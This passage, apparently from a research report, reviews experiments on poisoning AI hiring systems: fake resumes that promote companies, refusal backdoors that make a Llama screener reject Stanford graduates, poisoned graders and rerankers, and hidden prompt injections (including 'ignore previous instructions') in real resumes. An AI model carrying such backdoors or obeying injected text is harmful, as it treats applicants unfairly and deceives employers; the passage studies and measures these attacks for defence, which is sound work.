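FutureFit AI, a career platform, supplied 10,017 resumes in technology and 10,373 in business, with each set covering about 12,000 companies. Yamashita and colleagues called a company small if it had fewer than 200 employees and large if it had more than 10,000, and chose 100 targets of each kind. To measure success, they took the share of job seekers whose top ten included a target company after the attack and divided it by the share before, so a result of 1 means no change.

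| Fake resumes added | Small, technology | Small, business | Large, technology | Large, business | Best simpler attack on small technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 10) | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 1% (about 100) | 4.98 | 3.56 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 5% (about 500) | 15.46 | 9.57 | 3.80 | 2.81 | 4.49 |
| 10% (about 1,000) | 23.17 | 10.48 | 3.36 | 2.88 | 7.90 |

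The multiples are large partly because small companies start out on very few lists. If the model recommended ten companies to each of the 10,017 people in technology and spread the recommendations evenly, each company would appear on about nine lists. Multiplying nine by 1.32 adds about three lists, and multiplying it by 23 brings the total to about 200. A typical small company probably starts below nine, since well-known employers fill many of the places.

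The results at 0.1% are also uncertain. Yamashita and colleagues report one number per setting without error bars, and the four simpler attacks on small technology companies scored between 0.73 and 1.22. One of these attacks used career histories that GPT-4 wrote to promote the targets, but the targets became less visible. Still, FRANCIS scored above 1 and beat every simpler attack in all six company-promotion tests at that rate, so it probably has some effect with ten fake resumes, though the 1.32 could easily be too high or too low. At 10%, inserting the target company into random careers scored 7.90, about a third of FRANCIS's score.

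An extra experiment combined the two sectors into a set of about 20,000 resumes. The result was 1.14 with two fake resumes, 1.30 with ten and 1.58 with twenty. Ten fake resumes did about as well in the combined set as in either sector alone (1.32 and 1.23). That fits the finding from language models that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. However, the combined set had different targets, and these differences are small enough to be chance.

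### Why large companies were hard to demote

Demotion worked much less well than promotion. Lower numbers mean a more successful attack here:

| Fake resumes added | Small, technology | Small, business | Large, technology | Large, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

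Yamashita and colleagues attribute the resistance of large companies to how often they appear in the real data, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose 300 of 10,000 real resumes, or 3%, lead to one large company. An attacker can add resumes that lead elsewhere but can't delete the 300. Adding 1,000 fakes lowers the company's share to 2.7%, or 0.91 times what it was. This dilution alone would produce results close to the measured 0.93 and 0.94, although a company's place in the top ten doesn't have to follow its share of the data.

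Promotion has no such limit. If only three real resumes lead to a small company, adding 100 fake ones that lead there gives it about 34 times as many examples.

The figures for small companies hardly change as the number of fakes grows a hundredfold, and the same few values recur. This suggests that each figure depends on only a few lists, so the difference between 0.61 and 0.73 may not be meaningful.

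### Promoting people

User promotion is the closest of the three goals to Mara's situation. For people in technology who had never worked at a large company, the chance of appearing on a large company's shortlist rose by a factor of 1.11 with 0.1% fake resumes, 1.51 with 1% and 3.80 with 10%. In business, the factors were 0.98, 1.56 and 2.48. For a random fifth of the people in technology, the chance rose by a factor of 13.08 with 10% fake resumes. Yamashita and colleagues suspect that much of this gain went to people who had already worked at other large companies.

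Both tests promoted a whole group at once, and the random fifth alone had about 2,000 people. Neither shows whether a few fake resumes could lift one person above everyone else, which is what Mara would want. The results are more relevant to a training school that wants all its graduates to look more employable.

An accuracy check would probably miss the attack. The researchers added 1% fake resumes to their substitute model's data and trained it for another 20 passes. Its accuracy rose by 0.9% to 1.3%, compared with 1.0% to 1.2% without the fakes. They take this as a sign that FRANCIS writes realistic careers, but accuracy also barely changed with the cruder attacks, including the one that used random careers, so the result is weak evidence of realism.

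### Would fake careers work on a job platform now?

The models in the 2024 experiment learned only from lists of employers, so a fake career supplied both the input and the answer. Current systems mostly learn from what people do on the platform. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes LinkedIn's system, which counts an application as a good match between a person and a job, and a skipped or dismissed job as a bad one. When the system suggests candidates to recruiters, it counts a candidate who doesn't reply to a message as a bad match. Indeed's *Distilling Long-Tail User Behavior into Scalable Embeddings for Job Search* (2026) also discusses learning from long sequences of job seekers' actions.

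Invented jobs on a profile would therefore change these models' inputs but not supply the labels. To supply labels, the fake accounts would have to apply for some jobs, dismiss others and answer messages. That is more work than filling in a profile, and it gives the platform more behaviour to check. Fake employer accounts could help by sending the messages.

LinkedIn's newer search system is even harder to poison. Borisyuk and colleagues train its reranking model to imitate two larger models. One learned from users' actions, which fake accounts can produce. The other learned from relevance grades that a language model assigned using the company's written policy and examples graded by people. An attacker who flooded the action logs would still have no direct way to change those grades.

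Follow-up work on either experiment seems scarce. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) borrows the idea of invented work experience from Yamashita and colleagues but hides it in a resume that a language model screens, leaving the training data and the model unchanged. Limited access to data is probably one reason. Yu and colleagues know of no standard public dataset for matching people with jobs, because resumes are so sensitive, and Yamashita and colleagues can share theirs only with researchers who sign an agreement. Repeating the FRANCIS experiment on a current ranker would require a job platform's help.

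## What happened when researchers poisoned language models that screen and score?

A language-model screener is easier to study than a job platform's ranker because anyone can download an open model and fine-tune it on a small set of resumes. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, did this to make a screener reject graduates of one university. This seems to be the only published experiment that poisoned a language model for screening resumes. Most other research on these screeners tests what applicants can write and doesn't alter the model. For example, *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* tried four kinds of manipulation in four parts of the resume. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* found that injected self-promotion helped reliably only when the candidates were similar in quality and few of them used it.

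### How a refusal becomes a rejection

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. Al Mamun and colleagues used the same kind of training to make models refuse harmless requests about a topic or group of the attacker's choice. Their resume screener worked in two steps:

1. The model summarises the resume with the job's criteria in mind.
2. It reads the summary and decides whether the candidate fits the job.

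The poisoned examples taught the model to refuse the first step when the resume came from a Stanford graduate. In the second step, the model searches that refusal for qualifications, finds none, and rates the candidate a poor fit, so the attacker doesn't need any poisoned examples that describe Stanford graduates as bad candidates.

As with the small university in the toy ranker, the graduates list the trigger anyway, since they have no reason to think it will hurt them.

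The attacker in this study trains an adapter on poisoned data and publishes it for others to download. An applicant couldn't do this, but a rival university or a staffing agency could if it found an employer willing to use the adapter.

### The Stanford test

Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter for Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on about 5,000 examples of resumes and job descriptions. They tested the resulting screener on 100 resumes from Stanford graduates who fit the job, then on the same resumes with Stanford replaced by another university. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the screener rejected 27% of the Stanford versions and 2% of the others. The paper gives the gap as 27%, but the two rates differ by 25 percentage points.

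The two sets of resumes were otherwise identical, so differences between the candidates can't explain the gap. The gap is also too large to be chance, even with only 100 pairs, but its exact size is less certain. By the usual calculation, the true rejection rate for this model could be anywhere from about 19% to 36%. Training the model again might also give a different result, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

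The comparison assumes that an unpoisoned screener would treat both versions alike. If it would normally favour Stanford graduates, the poisoning had a larger effect than the gap suggests. The experiment also covered only Stanford, which appears often in pretraining data, and a model might respond differently to the name of a small college.

If the 1% refers to the 5,000 resume examples, about 50 poisoned examples were enough. That is close to the 50 to 90 that switched GPT-3.5 to German, but the resume model's training went through the data 50 times. In the James Bond experiment, ten passes had a much stronger effect than two, so 50 examples would probably do less in a shorter training run.

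The same paper planted refusals in several chatbots, which gives some idea of how much the model and the task matter:

| Task | Model | Poisoning rate | Refused or rejected for the target | For others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening resumes (Stanford) | Llama 2 13B | 1% | 27% | 2% |
| Medical questions (South Asian patients) | Llama 7B | 1% | 23% | Close to 0% |
| Nine kinds of everyday request (one ethnic group) | Llama 2 7B | 1% | Up to 40% | Under 10% |
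| General questions (average of four targets) | Llama 2 7B | 2% | 68% | About 2% |
| General questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | About 72% | About 4% |
| Questions about one party's health policy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 76% | About 3% |

Llama 3.1, which is about a year newer than Llama 2, was no harder to poison. Nobody has published the resume test on a current model, so it is hard to say what would happen with one.

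In the medical experiment, the training happened in a different order. The researchers poisoned the adapter first and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 real exchanges between doctors and patients, which weakened the planted refusals but didn't remove them. An employer that downloads an adapter and then trains it on its own records would be doing much the same thing.

The last row suggests that planting a narrow behaviour takes fewer examples than planting a broad one. The resume result doesn't fit this well. Refusing to summarise one university's resumes is also narrow, yet 1% poisoning produced only 27% rejection. The format may be part of the reason, since Al Mamun and colleagues found that the same share of poisoned data caused about 1.5 times as many refusals when the examples were questions and answers instead of summaries.

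### Why refusal is easy to teach

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that a refusal is cheaper to plant than most other behaviours because the model already knows how to refuse. They measure cost by how far the attack has to shift the model's probabilities for its possible answers. If the model refuses a request with probability p before the attack and α afterwards, the smallest possible cost is

α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − p))

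If a model shows a behaviour 1% of the time and an attacker wants to raise that to 27%, the required KL divergence from the original model is 0.67 nats. If the behaviour starts at 0.01%, it is 1.90 nats. Changing the wording of the answers as well adds a second term, which can't be negative.

According to the paper, refusal has a lower cost than the other behaviour if it starts at least as likely, or if the second cost is above zero. The first condition is enough when the attacker is raising both probabilities, but the second isn't enough by itself. For example, if refusal starts at a probability of 0.01%, the other behaviour starts at 1% and the second cost is 0.5, refusal costs 1.90 and the other behaviour costs 1.17. In practice, models trained for safety refuse often enough that the first condition will usually hold. In a test on 100 prompts, teaching Llama 2 to refuse took smaller changes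 to its weights than teaching it unfamiliar answers.

The same reasoning suggests that an attacker could teach a screener to reject one group rather than refuse to answer. "Not a good fit" is already one of a screener's most common answers, so this should be at least as easy to teach. It would also be harder to notice than the refusals in the Stanford experiment, which anyone reading the summaries would have seen and a simple program could have counted.

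### Language models that grade text

Many developers use one language model to grade the answers of another. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone poisons the grader. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on 100,000 answers, each with its question, a written rubric and a grade from 1 to 5. They also trained a second model to put the trigger in every answer it wrote, much as the seller's customers put the Corvane line in every resume. The grader then graded that model's answers to 80 questions.

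Tong and colleagues compared attackers with three levels of access. The first controls only the text, and can post excellent answers containing the trigger and hope that someone collects them. The researchers simulated this attack, called clean-label poisoning, by adding the trigger to training answers that already had the top grade of 5. The second is a dishonest annotator who controls the text and the labels, so the researchers added the trigger to random answers and changed the grades to 5. The third has full access and also chooses which examples to poison. For this attack, the researchers used only answers with lower grades, so that only the trigger could explain the 5.

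The table gives the average grade before and after poisoning 10% of the data, with the share of answers that got a 5 afterwards in brackets.

| Access | Rare word ("cf") | Biblical style | Fixed grammatical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 → 2.33 (1%) | 1.55 → 1.24 (0%) | 1.39 → 1.34 (0%) |
| Text and labels | 1.35 → 2.96 (25%) | 2.38 → 4.62 (85%) | 1.38 → 1.70 (10%) |
| Full | 1.51 → 4.90 (94%) | 1.77 → 4.00 (63%) | 1.77 → 4.71 (88%) |

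The paper summarises the text-only result as 20% score inflation, which is one point on a five-point scale. That increase occurred only with the rare word; the other two triggers slightly lowered the grade. You et al. found the opposite in their clean-label attacks on film reviews, where biblical style worked far better than "cf". They poisoned 1% of their data rather than 10%, and their model only classified reviews as positive or negative, so the difference in results has several possible explanations.

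For hiring, the share of 5s matters more than the average, because an employer that can interview 20 of 400 applicants will mostly look at the top grades. With text alone, the attacker's answers almost never got a 5. Even that result depended on all 10,000 poisoned examples having the top grade, whereas most of the certificate seller's customers didn't get an interview.

The attack also worked on two other open models of similar size when the attacker had full access. The average grade rose from 1.53 to 4.81 on Qwen1.5 and from 1.45 to 4.69 on Llama 3.

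### The result at 1% poisoning

*BADJUDGE* is best known for claiming that poisoning 1% of the data triples the attacker's score. That result assumes the attacker has full access, and 1% of the data is still 1,000 examples. The score rose from 1.4 to 4.6 in the main text, but from 2.03 to 4.54 in the appendix's detailed results. The effect is large in both versions, though the appendix figures show the score slightly more than doubling.

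The main text and the appendix differ more on whether anyone would notice the attack. The main text reports a small loss of clean accuracy, about 5%, while the appendix shows it falling by half, from 45% to 22.5%.

Clean accuracy here means how often the grader gives exactly the same grade as GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. With 80 answers, each counts for 1.25 percentage points. Across the 18 main experiments, including those that lowered a competitor's grade, clean accuracy fell by about 5.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.7. It rose by 12.5 points in the text-only attack with the rare word, though it seems unlikely that poisoning improved the grader. The measure is too noisy to show that the poisoned graders would pass a careful check.

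### Comparing two answers instead of grading one

Tong and colleagues also trained graders to pick the better of two answers. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word as the trigger, the attacker's answer won 95% of the time, up from 22.5%. But accuracy on clean inputs fell from 79% to 54%, which is close to guessing. The stylistic and grammatical triggers failed, with the attacker's answer winning 10% and 6% of comparisons, less often than before the attack.

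The rare word also didn't help when the attacker controlled the labels but could only poison randomly chosen examples. Entries containing it won 25% of comparisons after the poisoning, compared with 27.5% before. So an employer that ranks applicants by comparing them in pairs may be somewhat harder to attack, at least for someone who can't choose which records to poison. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for attacks that leave the model unchanged. Short phrases added to a text fool graders that give scores more easily than graders that compare texts.

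### How far grading answers resembles grading resumes

A grader of this kind does nearly the same job as a language-model screener. It gives a text a numerical score based on written criteria, and it learns to do so from examples that people or other models have labelled. The attacker controls the text being graded, and the method doesn't require that text to be an answer to a question.

The graders' training data are quite different from hiring data, though. Each of the five grades was equally common, so a fifth of the examples already had the grade the attacker wanted. A much smaller share of applicants get interviews, so an attacker who can change only the text would have few records to use. Hiring labels are also noisier, because a recruiter's decision often depends on things that aren't in the file, whereas a grader learns from a rubric and a model answer that explain the grade.

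The test also started with poor answers, graded mostly between 1.3 and 1.8, which left a lot of room to improve. A good resume has less room to gain points but may need only a small increase to pass the cut-off. Mara, ranked 180th, would have to overtake 160 people, and whether a one-point rise would be enough depends on how closely the grades cluster.

A resume-screening prompt also contains text the applicant didn't write. When Tong and colleagues, with full access, put the trigger in the question, the average grade rose from about 1.5 to 3.8. With the trigger in the rubric, it rose to 4.4. The equivalent in hiring would be a phrase in the job post. If that phrase raised every applicant's grade equally, the ranking wouldn't change, so it would matter only to an employer that interviews everyone above a fixed score.

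### Triggers that reverse the order

A phrase in the job post could do more than that if it changed how the model compares applicants. In the toy ranker, a trigger that both applicants share cancels out, but a neural network can learn something closer to

score = merit × (1 − 2u)

where u is 1 if the job post contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. With the phrase, an applicant with a merit of 2 scores −2, and the weakest applicant comes first.

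Evidence that poisoned data can plant triggers in scoring models comes from reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. They learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better, so they resemble resume rankers trained on pairs of applicants. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes backdoors in which a trigger in the prompt, which both answers share, reverses the model's preference between them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses poisoned pairs to teach a reward model to prefer harmful answers when the user's request contains a trigger phrase. According to *GREAT* (2025), earlier studies found that poisoning 1% to 5% of such preference data was enough to steer a model's behaviour.

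Some chatbot training avoids this problem by replacing people's preferences with a rule that checks the answer, which works for mathematics or code. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that an attacker then has no preference labels to corrupt. Hiring has no such rule because no program can verify which candidate was better.

Another recent result suggests that scoring may be easier to corrupt than writing. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs used to train two chatbots. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but were much less likely to write such answers to new prompts. The preference alone would be enough to corrupt a ranker, which never has to write anything. But the paper tested that preference on pairs the models had trained on, so the test doesn't show how they would rank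 new ones.

### Search models and rerankers

The grammar-error attack by Long and colleagues came before all of this. It is often summarized by the figure 0.048%, which is the share of planted passages in the collection. The poisoning rate was 20%.

Two of the researchers' smaller experiments are relevant to hiring. In the first, they stopped using poisoned passages as wrong answers to other questions during training, and the attack's success rate on one question set rose from 10% to 50%. In the second, they compared types of writing error as triggers. Wrong verb forms and badly chosen words each worked about 20% of the time, while wrong prepositions worked only 2% of the time. A trigger based on writing mistakes could therefore affect people writing in a second language differently, depending on which mistakes they make.

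Tong and colleagues poisoned a reranker, a model that re-orders a shortlist from a first search. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and added the trigger "cf" to 20,000 of 200,000 training passages. In a test with 6,980 searches, the passage with the trigger came first 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the clean model, which is about what chance would give among 150 passages. Ordinary ranking quality, measured by how high the right passage came, was about 9% lower in the poisoned model.

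This experiment is the closest of the *BADJUDGE* experiments to the Corvane backdoor, because the model produces a ranking and the attack succeeds when its target comes first. The main difference is the 10% poisoning rate, which would require 1,000 poisoned records at the logistics company.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) found that most existing attacks using planted documents stopped working when a reranker trained only on harmless data re-ordered the search results. The paper's own, stronger attack got past the reranker, but part of that attack required access to the reranker's weights. A clean reranker could therefore help an employer, but not one whose reranker is itself poisoned.

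Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, instead poisoned the first stage, the search model behind an AI agent that runs several searches before it answers a question. They trained it on 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones, with triggers as ordinary as the words "author" and "how". They scored the agent's answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched the correct answer. The score was within two points of the original model's without the trigger, but fell by 19 to 31 points with it.

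The attacker in that study supplies the search model but can't add or change any documents. In one version, the attacker tries to keep a particular existing document in the results however the agent rewords its search. If recruiters used such an agent to search old applications, that document could be the resume of someone who applied years ago. The attacker can use common words as triggers because they control the whole training process. In the toy ranker, 1,000 honest resumes pulled the weight on "Excel" back down, but someone who supplies the finished model decides how much the honest examples count.

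### A screener that ignores one person

The experiment closest to targeting a named applicant comes from computer security. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained language models to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign, to 1,000 ordinary ones. In the test, the poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B dismissed every malicious alert from Alice. The versions trained on clean data dismissed 20% and 71% of them, respectively.

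The two poisoned models may have simply learned to call every alert benign, which would make the backdoor look perfect. Both scored 82.7% on the ordinary test alerts, down from 96% for the clean Llama and 86% for the clean Qwen. About 85% of those alerts were benign, so a model that dismissed all of them would still score fairly well. Qwen scored 17.3% before any training. That score and the poisoned models' 82.7% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if untrained Qwen called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign.

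The training data make this plausible. The ordinary set had only 150 malicious alerts, so after the poisoning about 40% of them had the wrong label. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models treated malicious alerts from other users, which would settle the question. A similar failure could go unnoticed in a resume ranker. At a company that interviews few applicants, a ranker that rejected everybody would match 95% or more of the records.

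### Changing the criteria instead of the data

There is still little research on poisoned graders. Al Masoud and colleagues went through 863 publications on the security of language-model graders and selected 45. Of those, only *BADJUDGE* poisoned a grader's training data. They included a preprint only if one of its researchers had more than 5,000 citations, so they probably missed some newer work.

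Their review also covers a 2026 study by Ding and colleagues in which the attacker edits only the grading rubric. The edited rubrics did well on standard tests but lowered the grader's accuracy on the attacker's chosen subjects by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated them as better written than the originals. The attack becomes poisoning only when someone trains another model on the grades, because the grader itself doesn't change. Ding and colleagues found that models trained this way picked up the bias.

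A company like Malt, which trains its ranker to imitate a large model's scores, might be exposed to this. Someone who could edit the instructions for scoring freelancers could influence thousands of labels without changing any profiles.

### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Trigger | What the attacker controls | Poisoning rate | Effect | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Mamun and colleagues, resume screener | Stanford degree | The whole adapter | 1% | 27% of suitable candidates rejected, against 2% | Not reported for resumes |
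| Tong and colleagues, grader | "cf" | Text only | 10% | Grade from 1.31 to 2.33 | 42.5% → 55% |
| Tong and colleagues, grader | "cf" | Text and labels | 10% | 1.35 to 2.96 | 42.5% → 46% |
| Tong and colleagues, grader | "cf" | Everything | 10% | 1.51 to 4.90 | 42.5% → 45% |
| Tong and colleagues, grader | "cf" | Everything | 1% | 2.03 to 4.54 | 45% → 22.5% |
| Tong and colleagues, reranker | "cf" | Not specified | 10% | Ranked first 96.9% of the time, against 0.7% | Ranking quality 9% lower |
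| Long and colleagues, search model | Grammar errors | Text only, plus planted passages | 20% | In the top five for 9% to 52% of questions | Within about 1 point |
| Xu and colleagues, search model | "author", "how" or "##" | The whole model | 9% | Answer score 19 to 31 points lower | Within 2 points |
| Karlsen and Eilertsen, alert screener | The name "Alice" | Text and labels | 9% | All her malicious alerts dismissed | 96% and 86% → 82.7% |

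In both attacks that worked with 1% of the training data poisoned, the attacker controlled the labels. Attackers who controlled only the text poisoned 10% or 20% of the data, and in both cases every poisoned example had the label they needed. At the logistics company, 1% is 100 records, which an insider could alter in an afternoon. An outsider would need at least 1,000 applications that recruiters marked "interviewed", and the company's whole file probably doesn't contain that many.

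These conversions assume that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number. None of the experiments in the table tested this by varying the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. If the number matters more, the two results at 1% have different implications, because the resume screener needed about 50 poisoned examples and the grader had 1,000.

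## Has a hiring system in use been skewed this way?

As of December 2026, no publicly confirmed case exists of someone deliberately poisoning the training data of a hiring system that employers were using. News reports and incident databases contain none, though there could be one in court records that no journalist has covered. The AI Incident Database's *Job applicants* page lists two incidents, neither of which involved altered training data. In one, a proposed class action from January 2026, two Californians allege that Eightfold AI gathered data on them and scored them for employers without the required notice. In the other, a security hole in McHire, the recruitment chatbot that McDonald's uses, exposed applicants' personal data. The OECD's *AI Hiring Tools Lead to Discriminatory Outcomes in US Recruitment* (2026) describes unlawful bias in automated screening but no attacker.

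### Hidden text in real resumes

The closest evidence from real hiring concerns hidden text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for words that software can extract from a resume but a person can't see on the page. (This is a different Zhang from the one who poisoned command-running agents.) The resumes came from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, in two sets, one from its product for matching applicants to jobs and the other from the applicant-tracking systems of many employers.

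| | Matching product | Applicant-tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Resumes | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged for hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Hidden skills, experience or similar | 90.5% of those flagged | 95.7% |
| Hidden instructions to the model | 9.5% | 4.3% |

By these figures, only about 140 of the 196,682 resumes contained an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions". Most of the others listed extra skills. Some repeated the job's requirements word for word, and some claimed a credential, such as a certificate in business continuity.

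Applicants were hiding text in resumes before employers used language models to screen them. From 2019 to 2023, between 0.6% and 0.8% of resumes in the applicant-tracking data had hidden text, probably aimed at keyword search. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise, and that applicants then grew more cautious as employers became aware of the practice.

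Kingery (2026) reports in a Duke University news article, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the share in the matching product fell from around 1.5% to 1.0%. Both can be true only if hireEZ was handling roughly ten times as many resumes by the end, so the growth came from higher volume, not from the trick becoming more popular.

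### How good were the detectors?

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The Hybrid Cascade Detector first runs simple checks for tiny fonts, text that nearly matches its background and text that leaves almost no mark on the page. A language model then classifies only the suspicious passages, labeling each as attempted manipulation or an accident. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer uses a model that can process images to compare the rendered pages with the extracted text and find words that appear only in the extracted text.

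The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 resumes and checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Resumes | Checked by hand | Found to contain deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Hybrid detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision (the share of flagged resumes that were real cases), weighted by group size, was 86.1% for the hybrid detector and 92.7% for the visual one. The hybrid detector's false alarms were mostly design elements and leftovers from file conversion, while the visual detector sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden. The researchers used the hybrid detector for the full count because it was about 18 times as fast and cost a hundredth of a cent per resume.

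They call the resulting 1% a conservative lower bound, but it could be slightly too high. If the 86.1% precision holds for both sets, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged resumes were real cases, or 0.9% of the total. The 1% could also be much too low. Finding no cases in 100 unflagged resumes is consistent with up to about 3% of all unflagged resumes being real cases, which would bring the total close to 4%.

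Existing detectors for prompt injection did badly on these files because they look for commands. On a test set of 10,000 resumes, 100 of which had hidden text, one detector found seven of the 100 and another found five. A third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the other resumes. The new detectors compare what a person sees with what a machine extracts, so they would miss Mara's Corvane line, which she writes in visible text.

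### When would hidden text become poisoning?

Hidden text in resumes could poison a model if the company keeps the extracted text, including the hidden words, and later trains on it. The resumes with hidden text would also need to get favourable labels more often than their visible contents explain. The hireEZ resumes came without records of employers' decisions, so they can't show whether that happened.

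One percent of the logistics company's 10,000 files is 100, twice the number of poisoned resumes that gave the toy ranker a strong backdoor. But the 50 poisoned resumes all named the same invented certificate and were all labeled "interviewed". The text that real applicants hide varies and mostly lists ordinary skills, which make poor triggers because honest resumes list them too.

The labels would also often weaken the trick. Suppose 30 weak applicants hide "demand forecasting" in their resumes, the ranker sends them all to the recruiter, and the recruiter, who sees only the visible page, rejects 28. A ranker retrained on those decisions would learn to value demand forecasting less, and would give lower scores to applicants who really can do it. The trick would grow stronger only if the company labelled everyone the ranker selected as a good match, which is the weakness in the retraining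 loop described earlier.

Templates might be a more serious concern. Tianlong Chen, a co-author of the study who used to work at hireEZ, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. A popular template would put the same unusual string into the resumes of many unconnected people, some of them strong candidates. A backdoor needs this kind of repetition, and the applicants wouldn't have to know about it. There is no evidence that anyone has distributed a template for this purpose.

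### Does the text change what a screener decides?

Zhang and colleagues chose not to test whether the hidden text worked, to avoid harming real applicants. Even if it had an effect at hireEZ, a person would still have made every final screening decision, according to Kingery. Two controlled studies give some idea of what happens when a language model decides alone.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* used synthetic resumes for an IT support job, ten at a time. The researchers added one sentence to a resume and measured how many places it rose. The sentence either praised the candidate as exceptionally well qualified or told the model to classify the candidate as superior to everyone else. When all ten candidates had five years of experience, the average gains were:

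| Model | Praise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 places | 4.1 places |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.6 places | 2.4 places |

A resume that starts at a random position among ten and always finishes first gains 4.5 places on average, so DeepSeek ranked the altered resume at or near the top almost every time.

In a second test, half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. With DeepSeek, the instruction moved the less experienced candidates up an average of 6.5 places out of a possible 7. The more experienced candidates gained only about 2 places, but they had little room to rise. Praise moved the less experienced candidates up only 3 places with DeepSeek and not at all with GPT-4o mini.

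The gains shrank as more candidates used the trick. With DeepSeek, the chance of moving up approached zero once about eight of the ten resumes contained the praise. Much of this is simple arithmetic. If k of ten equal candidates add the sentence and the model always puts them first, their average gain is

(10 − k) / 2

This gives an average gain of 4.5 places if one candidate cheats, 2.5 if five do, 1 if eight do and none if all ten do. When everyone cheats, the average gain is therefore zero even if every altered resume completely fools the model. Under the same assumptions, honest candidates lose k/2 places on average, so their losses grow as more candidates cheat. If eight of the ten cheated, the other two would drop an average of 4 places each.

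Real applicant pools seem to be far from that point. At a rate of 1%, about four of the logistics company's 400 applicants would have hidden text, and the experiment suggests that manipulation works best when it is rare. But the result may not carry over directly, because the experiment used pools of ten and a single job description. Its sentences also resemble the hidden instructions that were uncommon in the hireEZ data rather than the more common skill lists.

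*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* did test hidden skill lists. The researchers took 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job posts and asked models to label each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They counted an attack as successful if the label went up. These are results for half of the model set-ups they tested:

| Model | Hidden keywords | Hidden work experience | Instruction | Hidden changes to the job's requirements |
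|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 40% | 13% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 8% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 29% | 39% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9% | 17% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 94% | 97% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

Hidden keywords worked least well on most models, although real applicants hide them more than anything else. The applicants may be wrong about what works. Another explanation, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that many hiring systems sort a resume into fields and match keywords before any language model judges it. Hidden skills could pass through those steps, while a hidden command would probably get lost. The LinkedIn test had no such steps, so it can't show which explanation is right.

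Neil Gong, another co-author of the hireEZ study, told Kingery that a few years ago these attacks would have been "completely effective". The table doesn't show steady improvement since then. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was much easier to fool than the older GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 mini's results varied widely with the amount of reasoning it used. All of these models are now well behind the best available, and an employer would have to test the one it uses.

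Some of the lowest rates in the table could be noise. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently from one attempt to the next. If a language model's label also varies between runs, it will sometimes go up even when the hidden text had no effect. Noise is less likely to explain the larger effects. Three people with hiring experience agreed that 19 of the test pairs were bad matches. The models accepted about 5% of these without manipulation and 42% with it, averaged over models and attacks.

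Defending the screener made it reject more honest candidates. The researchers added a rule to the prompt that told the model to reject anyone who was trying to cheat. In their main comparison of defences, the rule cut the success rate of hidden work experience from 41% to 21%, but hidden changes to the job's requirements still succeeded about 81% of the time. The rule also cut the share of unaltered resumes that the model accepted from 46% to 34%, so more than a quarter of the honest candidates it would have accepted were rejected. Combining the rule with special training worked better against every attack but lowered the acceptance rate for unaltered resumes to 27%.

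### Amazon's abandoned model

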